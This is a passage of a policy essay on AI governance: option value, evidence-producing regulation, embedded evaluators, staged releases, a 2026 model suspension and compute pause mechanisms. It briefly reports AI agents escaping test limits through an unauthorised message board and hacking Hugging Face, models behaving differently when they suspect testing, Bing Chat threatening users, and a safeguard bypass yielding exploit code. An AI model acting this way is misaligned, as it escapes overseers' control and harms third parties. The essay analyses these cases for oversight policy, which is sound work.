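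Sunstein's objection to the strong precautionary principle applies here too, because there may be irreversible losses on every side. Cutting emissions, for example, requires investment that nobody can recover. Halting AI would also cause irreversible losses. According to Bostrom, about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligent AI could eventually prevent many of these deaths. If he is right, some people would die during a pause who would otherwise have lived.

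Pommeret and Prieur's *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* explains that irreversible environmental damage favours acting sooner, while the irrecoverable cost of a policy favours acting later. Ha-Duong's *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* (1998) estimates which effect is larger for climate change. In his model, governments could cut emissions sharply for two decades or stay close to business as usual. In 2020, after learning whether climate damage would be high or low, they would choose a stricter or looser limit on carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Governments that had delayed would need sudden, expensive cuts to meet the stricter limit, while those that had acted early would have spent more than necessary if the damage turned out to be low.

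Ha-Duong's central case assumed a 10% chance of high damage. If governments ignored the prospect of learning, early cuts seemed to cost 0.51% of gross world product more than delay. Once he included that prospect, the difference fell to 0.26%, so delay was still cheaper. The option value of early cuts was therefore 0.25% of gross world product, or about $50 billion at the time, which was about half the apparent extra cost of acting early.

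Ha-Duong also varied assumptions such as how quickly energy systems can change and how much weight to give the future. The option value favoured early cuts in six of the ten cases and delay in four, but it never changed which policy was better. In all ten, the prospect of learning narrowed the gap between the policies, because people who can adapt later lose less from a wrong choice now. Other climate modellers disagreed about the direction of the effect. William Nordhaus found that uncertainty raised the best level of emissions cuts by about half, while Charles Kolstad found that, leaving catastrophes aside, irreversible investment mattered more than irreversible warming.

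People therefore have to compare what each choice would make impossible later, because irreversibility alone does not show that they should prevent a harm now. A temporary pause in AI development means losing some of the benefits, including some lives that AI would have saved, but people can usually resume development afterwards. Extinction leaves no one to correct the mistake. This favours waiting if the risk of extinction is substantial and the pause is likely to end. The case for waiting weakens as either condition becomes doubtful.

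### Does expecting to learn justify more caution?

Most real choices about AI are matters of degree. A company can give a model to a thousand users or a million, and a government can allow more or less computing power. The irreversibility effect is less dependable for such choices than for all-or-nothing ones.

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) study a product that people enjoy now but that may turn out to be toxic, with damage that depends on total consumption. They compare two societies that face the same danger, only one of which expects scientists to learn more about it. Should that society consume less today?

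Expecting to learn whether a product is harmful has two opposite effects on how much of it people consume now. They can adjust later, consuming more if it is safe and less if it is harmful, so they expect to be better off and have less reason to make sacrifices now. But their future also becomes less predictable, because their exposure to the product will depend on what scientists find, and cautious people respond by consuming less today.

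Which effect is stronger depends on people's preferences. Economists describe these with a utility function v(x), the satisfaction a person gets from consuming x. Risk aversion, −v″/v′, measures how much people dislike a gamble. Prudence, −v‴/v″, measures how strongly a riskier future motivates them to save. Gollier and colleagues prove that, even when people can undo their exposure, better information justifies more caution now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion.

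In a common type of utility function, a single number γ describes a person's attitude to risk. Risk aversion is then γ/x and prudence is (γ + 1)/x, so the condition holds only if γ is less than 1. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, and explaining the high returns on shares would require a value of about 30, so the condition may well fail.

Gollier and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation. When γ was 0.5, going from no information to the most informative signal they considered reduced present consumption from 10 to 4. If people also couldn't undo their exposure, consumption fell below 2. When γ was 2 and people could undo their exposure, better information led them to consume more. When they couldn't undo it, better information could raise or lower consumption, depending on how much they expected to learn.

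Irreversibility always favoured caution in the model, but other factors could outweigh it. The result concerns only the extra caution that comes from expecting to learn, so someone who thinks a product is dangerous may still have good reason to limit it, whether or not more research is coming.

For AI, the prospect of learning more supports caution most clearly when a step can't be reversed. If a company runs a model on its own servers and can withdraw it, good monitoring may even be a reason to let more people use it now. That reasoning doesn't hold for an open-weight model, because the company can't withdraw the weights once it releases them.

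Companies may not wait even when waiting is best for society. Gollier and Treich (2003) explain in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy. An AI company that delays a release may lose customers to its rivals, while everyone shares the benefits of avoiding a catastrophe.

### Knowledge that comes only from use

The waiting example assumes that people will get new information whether or not they act. If they can learn what a technology does only by using it, they learn nothing by waiting. Ha-Duong quotes Fisher and Hanemann's conclusion that this strengthens the case for some development, even if the development is irreversible.

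Bostrom thinks much of the knowledge needed to make AGI safe will be easier to gain once the system exists. Until then, researchers have to work with weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards, they can examine the system itself and use it to speed up their work. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, somewhat slower progress for about a year, and diminishing returns after that. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards AGI and being ready to pause before fully deploying it. The plan depends on his guesses about when safety research will progress fastest, and on developers being able to study the system safely and willing to pause once they have it.

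A small trial can provide some of this knowledge without a full commitment. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of how firms adopt AI, distinguishes a limited pilot from waiting. Waiting preserves the option to adopt but teaches a firm nothing about its own use of the technology. The paper also cites Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal's warning that a series of decisions counts as a real option only if people have a credible right to act later, a limited possible loss and a real decision still to make.

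A limited loss is the hardest of these conditions to guarantee when the system being tested might be dangerous. Suppose a trial reduces the payoff by 5 and reveals which world we are in, but in the dangerous world the trial itself causes the catastrophe with probability k. If the two worlds are equally likely, the trial is worth 45 − 50k, so it is better than halting if k is below 90%. If catastrophe counts as −1,000, the trial is worth 45 − 500k and is better than halting only if k is below 9%.

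## Which ways of gathering information keep their value?

Much of the evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous already exists inside the companies that build it. Governments and outside researchers have five main ways to get it. They can make developers publish what they know, collect reports of incidents, protect employees who speak up, send in independent evaluators, and employ people who can test the systems themselves.

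Information is worth paying for only if it could change a decision.

| Measure | Decision it could change | Value in the favourable world | Value in the dangerous world | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer transparency | Whether to trust a company's precautions or impose others | Customers can compare products, and officials can avoid needless rules | Outsiders notice missing precautions | Companies publish vague or flattering documents |
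| Incident reporting | Whether to fix, restrict or withdraw a system | Companies repair ordinary faults sooner | Small failures give warning of large ones | Companies miss incidents or don't report them |
| Whistleblower protection | Whether officials investigate a company | Small, because there is less to reveal | Officials learn what a company is hiding | Employees stay silent, or are mistaken |
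| Independent evaluation | Whether to release a system or keep working on it | Users have better grounds for trusting a safe system | Evaluators find dangers the company missed | A weak test gives false reassurance |
| Technical capacity in government | Whether and how to intervene | Officials can tell a false alarm from a real one | Officials understand a warning in time to act | Companies withhold their systems |

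These measures sacrifice far less than halting AI would. Suppose that in the running example a reporting rule reduces the payoff by 1 in either world. When the two worlds are equally likely, the rule makes up for that loss if it helps people avert one in fifty of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen in the dangerous world. For someone who puts the chance of the dangerous world at 5%, it would have to help avert one in five. If catastrophe counts as −1,000, one in fifty is again enough at that 5% chance. Optimists therefore have most reason to support the measures that also bring everyday benefits, such as incident reporting.

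### Rules that produce evidence

People have often invoked "evidence-based policy" to argue for delaying AI regulation. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he argued that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that setting too high a standard of evidence makes the evidence harder to get. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on the label is process regulation. A lack of scientific knowledge is a reason to require the label, even when it can justify postponing the ban.

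They also argue that the existing evidence is skewed because companies choose what to disclose. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those flights had led engineers to neglect safety warnings.

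Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for regulators without assuming that any particular danger is real. Governments would set up institutes to study and test AI. Developers would register their most advanced systems, describe how each should behave, and document how much computing power they use. They would assess the risks, have an independent party do the same, and explain how they plan to reduce those risks. They would also monitor systems after release, describe their security measures, and state whether they have procedures for shutting a system down. Regulators would see all these documents in full, the public would see redacted versions, and courts could compare one developer's documents with another's. The last three goals are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and prompt reports of serious incidents.

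Without a requirement to document risks, companies have a reason not to write them down, because lawyers warn that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later sway a jury. If every developer has to document risks and regulators can read the documents, companies can no longer protect themselves by staying ignorant.

In February 2025 the three researchers checked seven jurisdictions against their list. The European Union had nine of the 15 goals fully in force and five partly. China and South Korea each had three fully in force. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States had only a government institute. Brazil had nothing in force, though a bill before its parliament covered six goals at least partly. No jurisdiction let courts make the comparison, and none fully required independent risk assessments. This count gives a labelling rule the same weight as an incident-reporting rule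 and doesn't measure enforcement.

Demands for more evidence have been used to delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 a scientist opposed to climate action wrote that the science was too uncertain to justify drastic steps. S. J. Green, who had helped run British American Tobacco's campaign of denial as its head of research, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

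These cases show that an industry can exploit uncertainty, but not that everyone who asks for evidence is doing so. The danger in these cases also turned out to be real, so we can't use them to judge how often calls for more evidence prevented a bad rule. Casper and colleagues warn against treating their opponents as a single group, but they object that five of the 17 people who signed a prominent 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the article did not disclose.

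Rishi Bommasani, that article's first author, was later a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom had requested from a group of academics. Its conclusions are close to those of Casper and colleagues. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues argue that policymakers should use evidence beyond harm that has already happened, including simulations, comparisons with earlier technologies, and tests in which experts deliberately try to make a system misbehave. One reason they give for not waiting is that early choices can be hard to change, as happened with the design of the internet. They recommend transparency rules, protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harm after release, but take no position on any particular bill.

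The remaining disagreement is mostly about substantive rules. The 2024 article argued for strong evidence before "highly committal" policies, and Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a ban. Both sides favour rules that produce information, as do many people who disagree about how dangerous AI is.

Companies might still object that 15 requirements are too many. Casper and colleagues answer that several big developers have already promised to meet the most burdensome ones, such as risk assessments. That answer works less well for small companies, which is why legislators usually exempt them. The other common objection is that reporting rules lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that if this happens, it will be because people found the information persuasive. This reply is good as long as officials also relax rules when the information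 is reassuring.

### What the law requires in late 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and submit summaries to the state of the risks from models they use only internally. Violations can cost up to $1 million each.

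New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it largely follows California's law, but it will give companies 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. Neither state requires an independent audit.

The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce any serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Much of the documentation goes to regulators, not the public.

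The American laws may not last. In 2026 Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to critics that the company had supported SB 53 when that was politically risky and had argued for a stronger version.

#### Incidents and near misses

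In July 2026, several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the British parliament's science and technology committee, then wrote to the minister for AI to ask which reporting rules applied and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter appears in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

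Reports of such incidents are useful whether AI turns out to be safe or dangerous. Hugging Face needs to repair its security either way, and other companies can check whether their own tests have the same weakness. If AI is dangerous, a failure that hurts nobody may give people warning before a harmful one. But California's definition of a reportable incident covers few near misses. It includes a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured as a result, though a separate category covers models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Lawmakers who want early warnings would need a broader definition, which would also bring in many reports of trivial faults.

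Companies also can't report what they haven't noticed. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for misuse, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risks as a result. Having to write a risk report gives a company an occasion to look for such gaps, but outsiders can't tell how many remain.

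#### Employees who speak up

Whistleblower protection imposes little burden because it requires no routine paperwork. Since August 2026, EU rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. California forbids companies to punish employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but only if their job includes managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who sees something alarming may have to rely on more general employment law.

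Employees who report their company can be mistaken or hold a grudge, and the company may suffer while officials investigate. Protecting employees who report confidentially to a regulator limits that harm and keeps trade secrets from competitors. The regulator still needs staff who can judge whether a technical complaint is serious.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why this misses a great deal. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the model might interfere with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its systems, which evaluators can't learn by testing the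 model alone. Apollo points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access much like that of its own employees. They have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them like colleagues. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It wants outsiders to examine this material and publish their conclusions. METR may publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reports for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand, such as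 customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations: METR; Apollo; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside them. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed, but the other terms differ.

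| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish | What the company may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its own assessments, with no company veto | Information in narrow categories set beforehand |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Two reports on methods, conclusions and limits | Confidential evidence, and remarks by staff that OpenAI won't confirm |
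| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring | Its own findings | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | A report on released models only | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

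Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain publicly how any redaction affects its conclusions. A more serious restriction is that if an employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. An employee who knows of such a problem might therefore still have to go to a regulator, which is one reason whistleblower protection is needed even with independent evaluation.

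Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot for which Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI decides which further requests for access to grant, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The complete findings, including those on internal-only models, go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will therefore learn nothing directly from the pilot about OpenAI's unreleased models, which may matter most for loss of control.

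Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the agreements fall short of that promise, though he welcomes them as a first step. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that the arrangement at Anthropic is not a meaningful check, because METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the people it examines, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. An accountant with ties that close to a client might have to step aside.

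Funding can also compromise an evaluator's independence. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better.

### Is the information good enough to act on?

METR had already begun reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods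 would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. METR was able to publish such a critical review, which is evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic to be candid, but not against the charge that it has no power.

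The review is somewhat reassuring about Anthropic's continued use of its current models, but much less so about the next generation, because limited capability stops being a protection as models improve.

A test that often misses danger can increase the risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safeguard would prevent half of the resulting catastrophes. The chance of catastrophe is then 10%. Suppose the company adds a test that detects a dangerous model only 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm, and that it halts if the test finds danger. After a clean result, there is still a 15% chance that the model is dangerous. If the company keeps the safeguard after a clean result, the overall chance of catastrophe falls to 7%. If it takes the clean result as proof of safety and drops the safeguard, the overall chance rises to 14%, higher than with no test.

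Companies can avoid this by treating a failed test as a reason to stop, but not a passed test as a reason to remove protections. They can also measure how often a test misses danger, for instance by planting known faults and counting how many the evaluators find. Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes.

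METR published two further assessments in November, after looking more closely at how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning. An outside opinion like this could change a decision, because a company has an interest in concluding that it has not yet reached its own warning threshold.

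Reviews have changed what companies publish. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in the spring, it expected the company to revise the public text and published an updated review to match. It is harder to know whether a review has ever changed what a company builds or releases. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions.

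### When disclosure helps rivals

The other November publication shows how little of the evidence may reach the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, a much broader scope than the categories announced in October. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and describe which kinds of evidence were missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that redactions mostly made no difference to METR's conclusions when it assessed four companies.

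Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliament's business committee, asked Anthropic for the full text. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a reply of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White confirmed METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. But the redacted details could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

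This is a real drawback of transparency. If the details would help every competitor automate its research, publishing them could bring forward the danger that METR was trying to measure. But a company can also use this argument to control which evidence about itself others may see, and outsiders can't check whether it is using the argument honestly.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between redacted documents for the public and full documents for the authorities, which would resolve much of this conflict. Byrne (2026) made a similar proposal the same day, asking Anthropic for a confidential copy by 11 December. But members of parliament may not be able to interpret such evidence themselves, and every extra reader adds some risk of a leak. A government body with its own technical staff and secure computers is better equipped to read it.

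Britain has such a body, the AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a Foreign Office minister said on 3 December that the institute still does this and has a strong relationship with Anthropic. But the testing is voluntary, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a British institute.

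Governments also have to keep their experts independent. In the letter, Onwurah questioned how Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, could take a senior role at Anthropic while still chairing a public agency that funds AI research. Few people have the skills to test frontier models, and AI companies want to hire them too.

A government with skilled staff but no right of access depends on the goodwill of the companies it is supposed to check. A company that refuses access to the British institute faces no penalty, whereas under the AI Act the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses.

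## Which measures keep choices open and mistakes reversible?

A regulator who learns that an AI system is dangerous can act only if someone can still withdraw it. Some decisions about AI may be permanent, while others take only a few hours to undo.

| Decision | Who has to act to undo it | What may remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Running a limited trial | The developer, by cutting off a few known users | Harm done during the trial |
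| Offering a hosted model | The developer, by shutting off access on its own servers | Whatever users have already made or learned with it |
| Depending on AI in critical systems | Every organisation that relies on it, by rebuilding another way of working | Lost skills, and disruption during the change |
| Releasing an open-weight model | Everyone who has a copy, by deleting it | Copies that nobody can find |
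| Making a lasting transfer of power | Whoever gained the power, by giving it up | The power itself, if its holders refuse |

Much of this order depends on how many people have to cooperate to reverse a measure. One company can shut off a hosted model, because users reach it over the internet and the parameters stay on the company's servers. Undoing an open-weight release requires everyone who has a copy to delete it. If 1,000 people have downloaded a model and each would independently delete it on request with a probability of 99%, the chance that all of them would is about 0.004%.

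People can come to depend on AI without anyone deciding that they should. A hospital that began scheduling operations with AI last month can go back to its old method. After ten years, the staff who knew that method may have retired, and the hospital would have to train others while patients wait. A hosted model therefore gets harder to withdraw the longer people use it, unless they keep a backup and practise switching to it.

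A lasting transfer of power is the hardest mistake to correct because it can disable every other remedy. If a government put its police and army under AI systems that only a few officials control, voters, courts and legislators might have no way to take back control. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release either, but all three can still respond to what people do with it.

Some decisions are less reversible than they look. If thieves copy a hosted model's parameters, the company loses control of them just as if it had published them. A trial is limited only if the system can't escape it, and OpenAI's agents escaped theirs when they hacked Hugging Face.

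### Releasing a system in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a system to a few users first and widens access only if the results are good. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) uses an economic model to work out when regulators should require staged releases.

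In the model, each person who uses an AI product gains from it but also imposes a small harm on everyone else. Society benefits from a release only if the gain exceeds the harm added up over the whole population. The developer bears at most its own share of that harm, so it will sometimes release a product that does more harm than good. Developers also tend to expect less harm than the regulator does.

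Suppose each user of a product gains 10, and the regulator thinks the harm to others is equally likely to be 0 or 30 per user. The average harm is 15, so releasing the product to a million people at once would lose 5 per person on average. A trial with 10,000 people would lose 50,000 on average. But if the trial revealed the true harm, the regulator could approve the product only if it was harmless, and the later release would be worth 5 million on average.

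The best policy in the model has two stages:

1. The regulator allows full release if the expected benefit already exceeds the expected harm. Otherwise it permits only a trial, and limits the number of users.
2. After seeing the results, the regulator either approves wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

Larger trials are more likely to produce useful information but expose more people to harm, so the limit balances the two.

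An ordinary tax on harm, which economists usually recommend over limits on activity, does not achieve the same result here. If developers had to pay for damage only after it happened, a developer in the example who expected harm of 2 per user would expect to keep 8 of every 10 it earned, and would release the product to everyone immediately. A company also can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, so it has little reason to worry about the excess.

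The other option is to charge developers in advance for the harm the regulator expects. This works in the second stage, when the regulator can charge nothing for a good product and take all the revenue from a bad one. It fails in the first stage, because the same tax leads an optimistic developer to run a large trial and a cautious one to run a small trial. To correct this, the regulator would need to know what each developer believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic because pessimists would pay less. A limit on users avoids the problem. Every developer in the model wants a trial at least as large as the one the regulator wants, so they all run one of the permitted size.

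A tax that took all revenue from a trial of the wrong size would also work, but it would effectively be a limit.

This result depends on trusting the regulator, because Guerreiro and colleagues use the regulator's beliefs to judge what is good for society. A regulator who exaggerated the danger would keep useful products off the market. The policy also requires that the release be reversible. If it isn't, the best regulator in their model simply allows the release if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm and forbids it otherwise. The developer of an open-weight model can still run it on its own servers for a few months before publishing the weights.

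Regulators could also loosen human oversight in stages. Suppose they let an AI system prescribe acne creams without a doctor's visit. A physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the system's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

Each stage makes a mistake a little harder to undo. In the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it. Later, the patient may already have used the treatment by the time the physician notices the mistake. In the final stage, physicians will never see some of the mistakes.

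If the physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, they can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 3%, since at that rate they would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one. After 500 patients without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6%. But an error that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a 5% chance of appearing among the first 500. Missing such a rare error is tolerable for acne creams, because doctors can usually treat the consequences, but a similar trial would be a poor way to find a rare fault that could kill thousands of people.

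### The suspension of June 2026

The best evidence on withdrawing a frontier model comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending software against attack.

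Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). When prompted in certain ways, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

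The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said it enabled a working cyber weapon. Sacks also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and revealed only minor, known flaws. The company later tried to reproduce the exploit demonstration with eight other models, most of them its own, and all eight succeeded. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, suspending Fable did little to keep that ability from attackers.

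Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 began to return on 1 July. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide within hours. But this case was unusually easy because the models were only three days old, so few organisations could have come to depend on them, and customers could switch to an older model from the same company. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks had used for years would be much harder. The suspension also could not undo anything people had already done with the models, such as finding a vulnerability or saving answers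 to train another system.

Even so, the suspension was disruptive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned businesses in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that they might have to find and redirect every internal tool, customer service and automated agent that used the models. Some of these might have switched to the newest model automatically. Rozenshtein noted that restricting foreign employees could also keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Some disruption outlasted the suspension, because the new filter blocks more harmless coding requests.

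#### An order without public reasons

The Commerce Department sent its order in a confidential letter, which Anthropic said gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that officials had cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals. They did not explain which military uses the models made possible. It is also unclear whether letting someone use a hosted model counts as an export, since the user never receives the parameters. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

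There were reasons to suspect favouritism. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* mentions the suspicion that officials wanted to hurt a company they disliked. But OpenAI also came under pressure. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in late June to offer its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations at first.

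None of this proves that officials abused their power, but without published reasons, outsiders had no good way to tell a justified emergency measure from retaliation. The same problem may arise again because, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the government reportedly finished a framework for frontier models in early August but declined to publish it.

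### When others can offer the same model

Withdrawing one model achieves less if people can soon get a similar one elsewhere. Two OpenAI models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 reproduced the exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests, and the June order covered none of them. Open-weight models limit the effect further. If the best of them were three months behind the leading hosted model and a government withdrew that model, anyone could download something comparable about three months later.

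Even a three-month delay can be valuable if people use it, for instance to repair the flaws that the withdrawn model could find, but otherwise it only postpones the problem.

A short gap would also complicate decisions about releasing open-weight models. Developers have a reason to wait, because waiting keeps their options open, but it has less effect if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model. If every developer reasons this way, however, each release becomes an excuse for the next, and developers keep releasing more capable models without anyone having judged them safe.

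Open-weight models do have benefits, since outside researchers can study them closely and customers gain an alternative to a few large companies. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting them cautiously while being ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected. They acknowledge that open releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. But restricting future releases wouldn't retrieve the models that are already out, so a government would have to change course before anyone published a truly dangerous one.

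### An off switch for AI development

The June order stopped people from using two of Anthropic's models, but it did not stop Anthropic or anyone else from training new ones. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose a much broader measure, an off switch that would give governments the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI development worldwide if a decision is made to do so. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards loss of control as the default outcome of superintelligent AI.

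Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe how such a system might work. Their "pause button" would control computing power, because training the most capable models takes a great deal of it. It has three parts:

- **Technical controls** in the hardware would limit how much training a group of chips can do. Some chips might need a licence to keep working, or might connect only to an approved set of other chips.
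- **Tracing** would show where the chips are. Governments would keep a global registry, and sellers would have to check who their customers are.
- **Regulation** would set the limits and give them legal force, through export controls and production quotas.

Each part needs rules, a way to enforce them and a way to check that people comply. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to taxation, where the tax code sets rates, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors look for evasion. They acknowledge that some of the hardware controls are not ready and that governments have not yet agreed on any of this.

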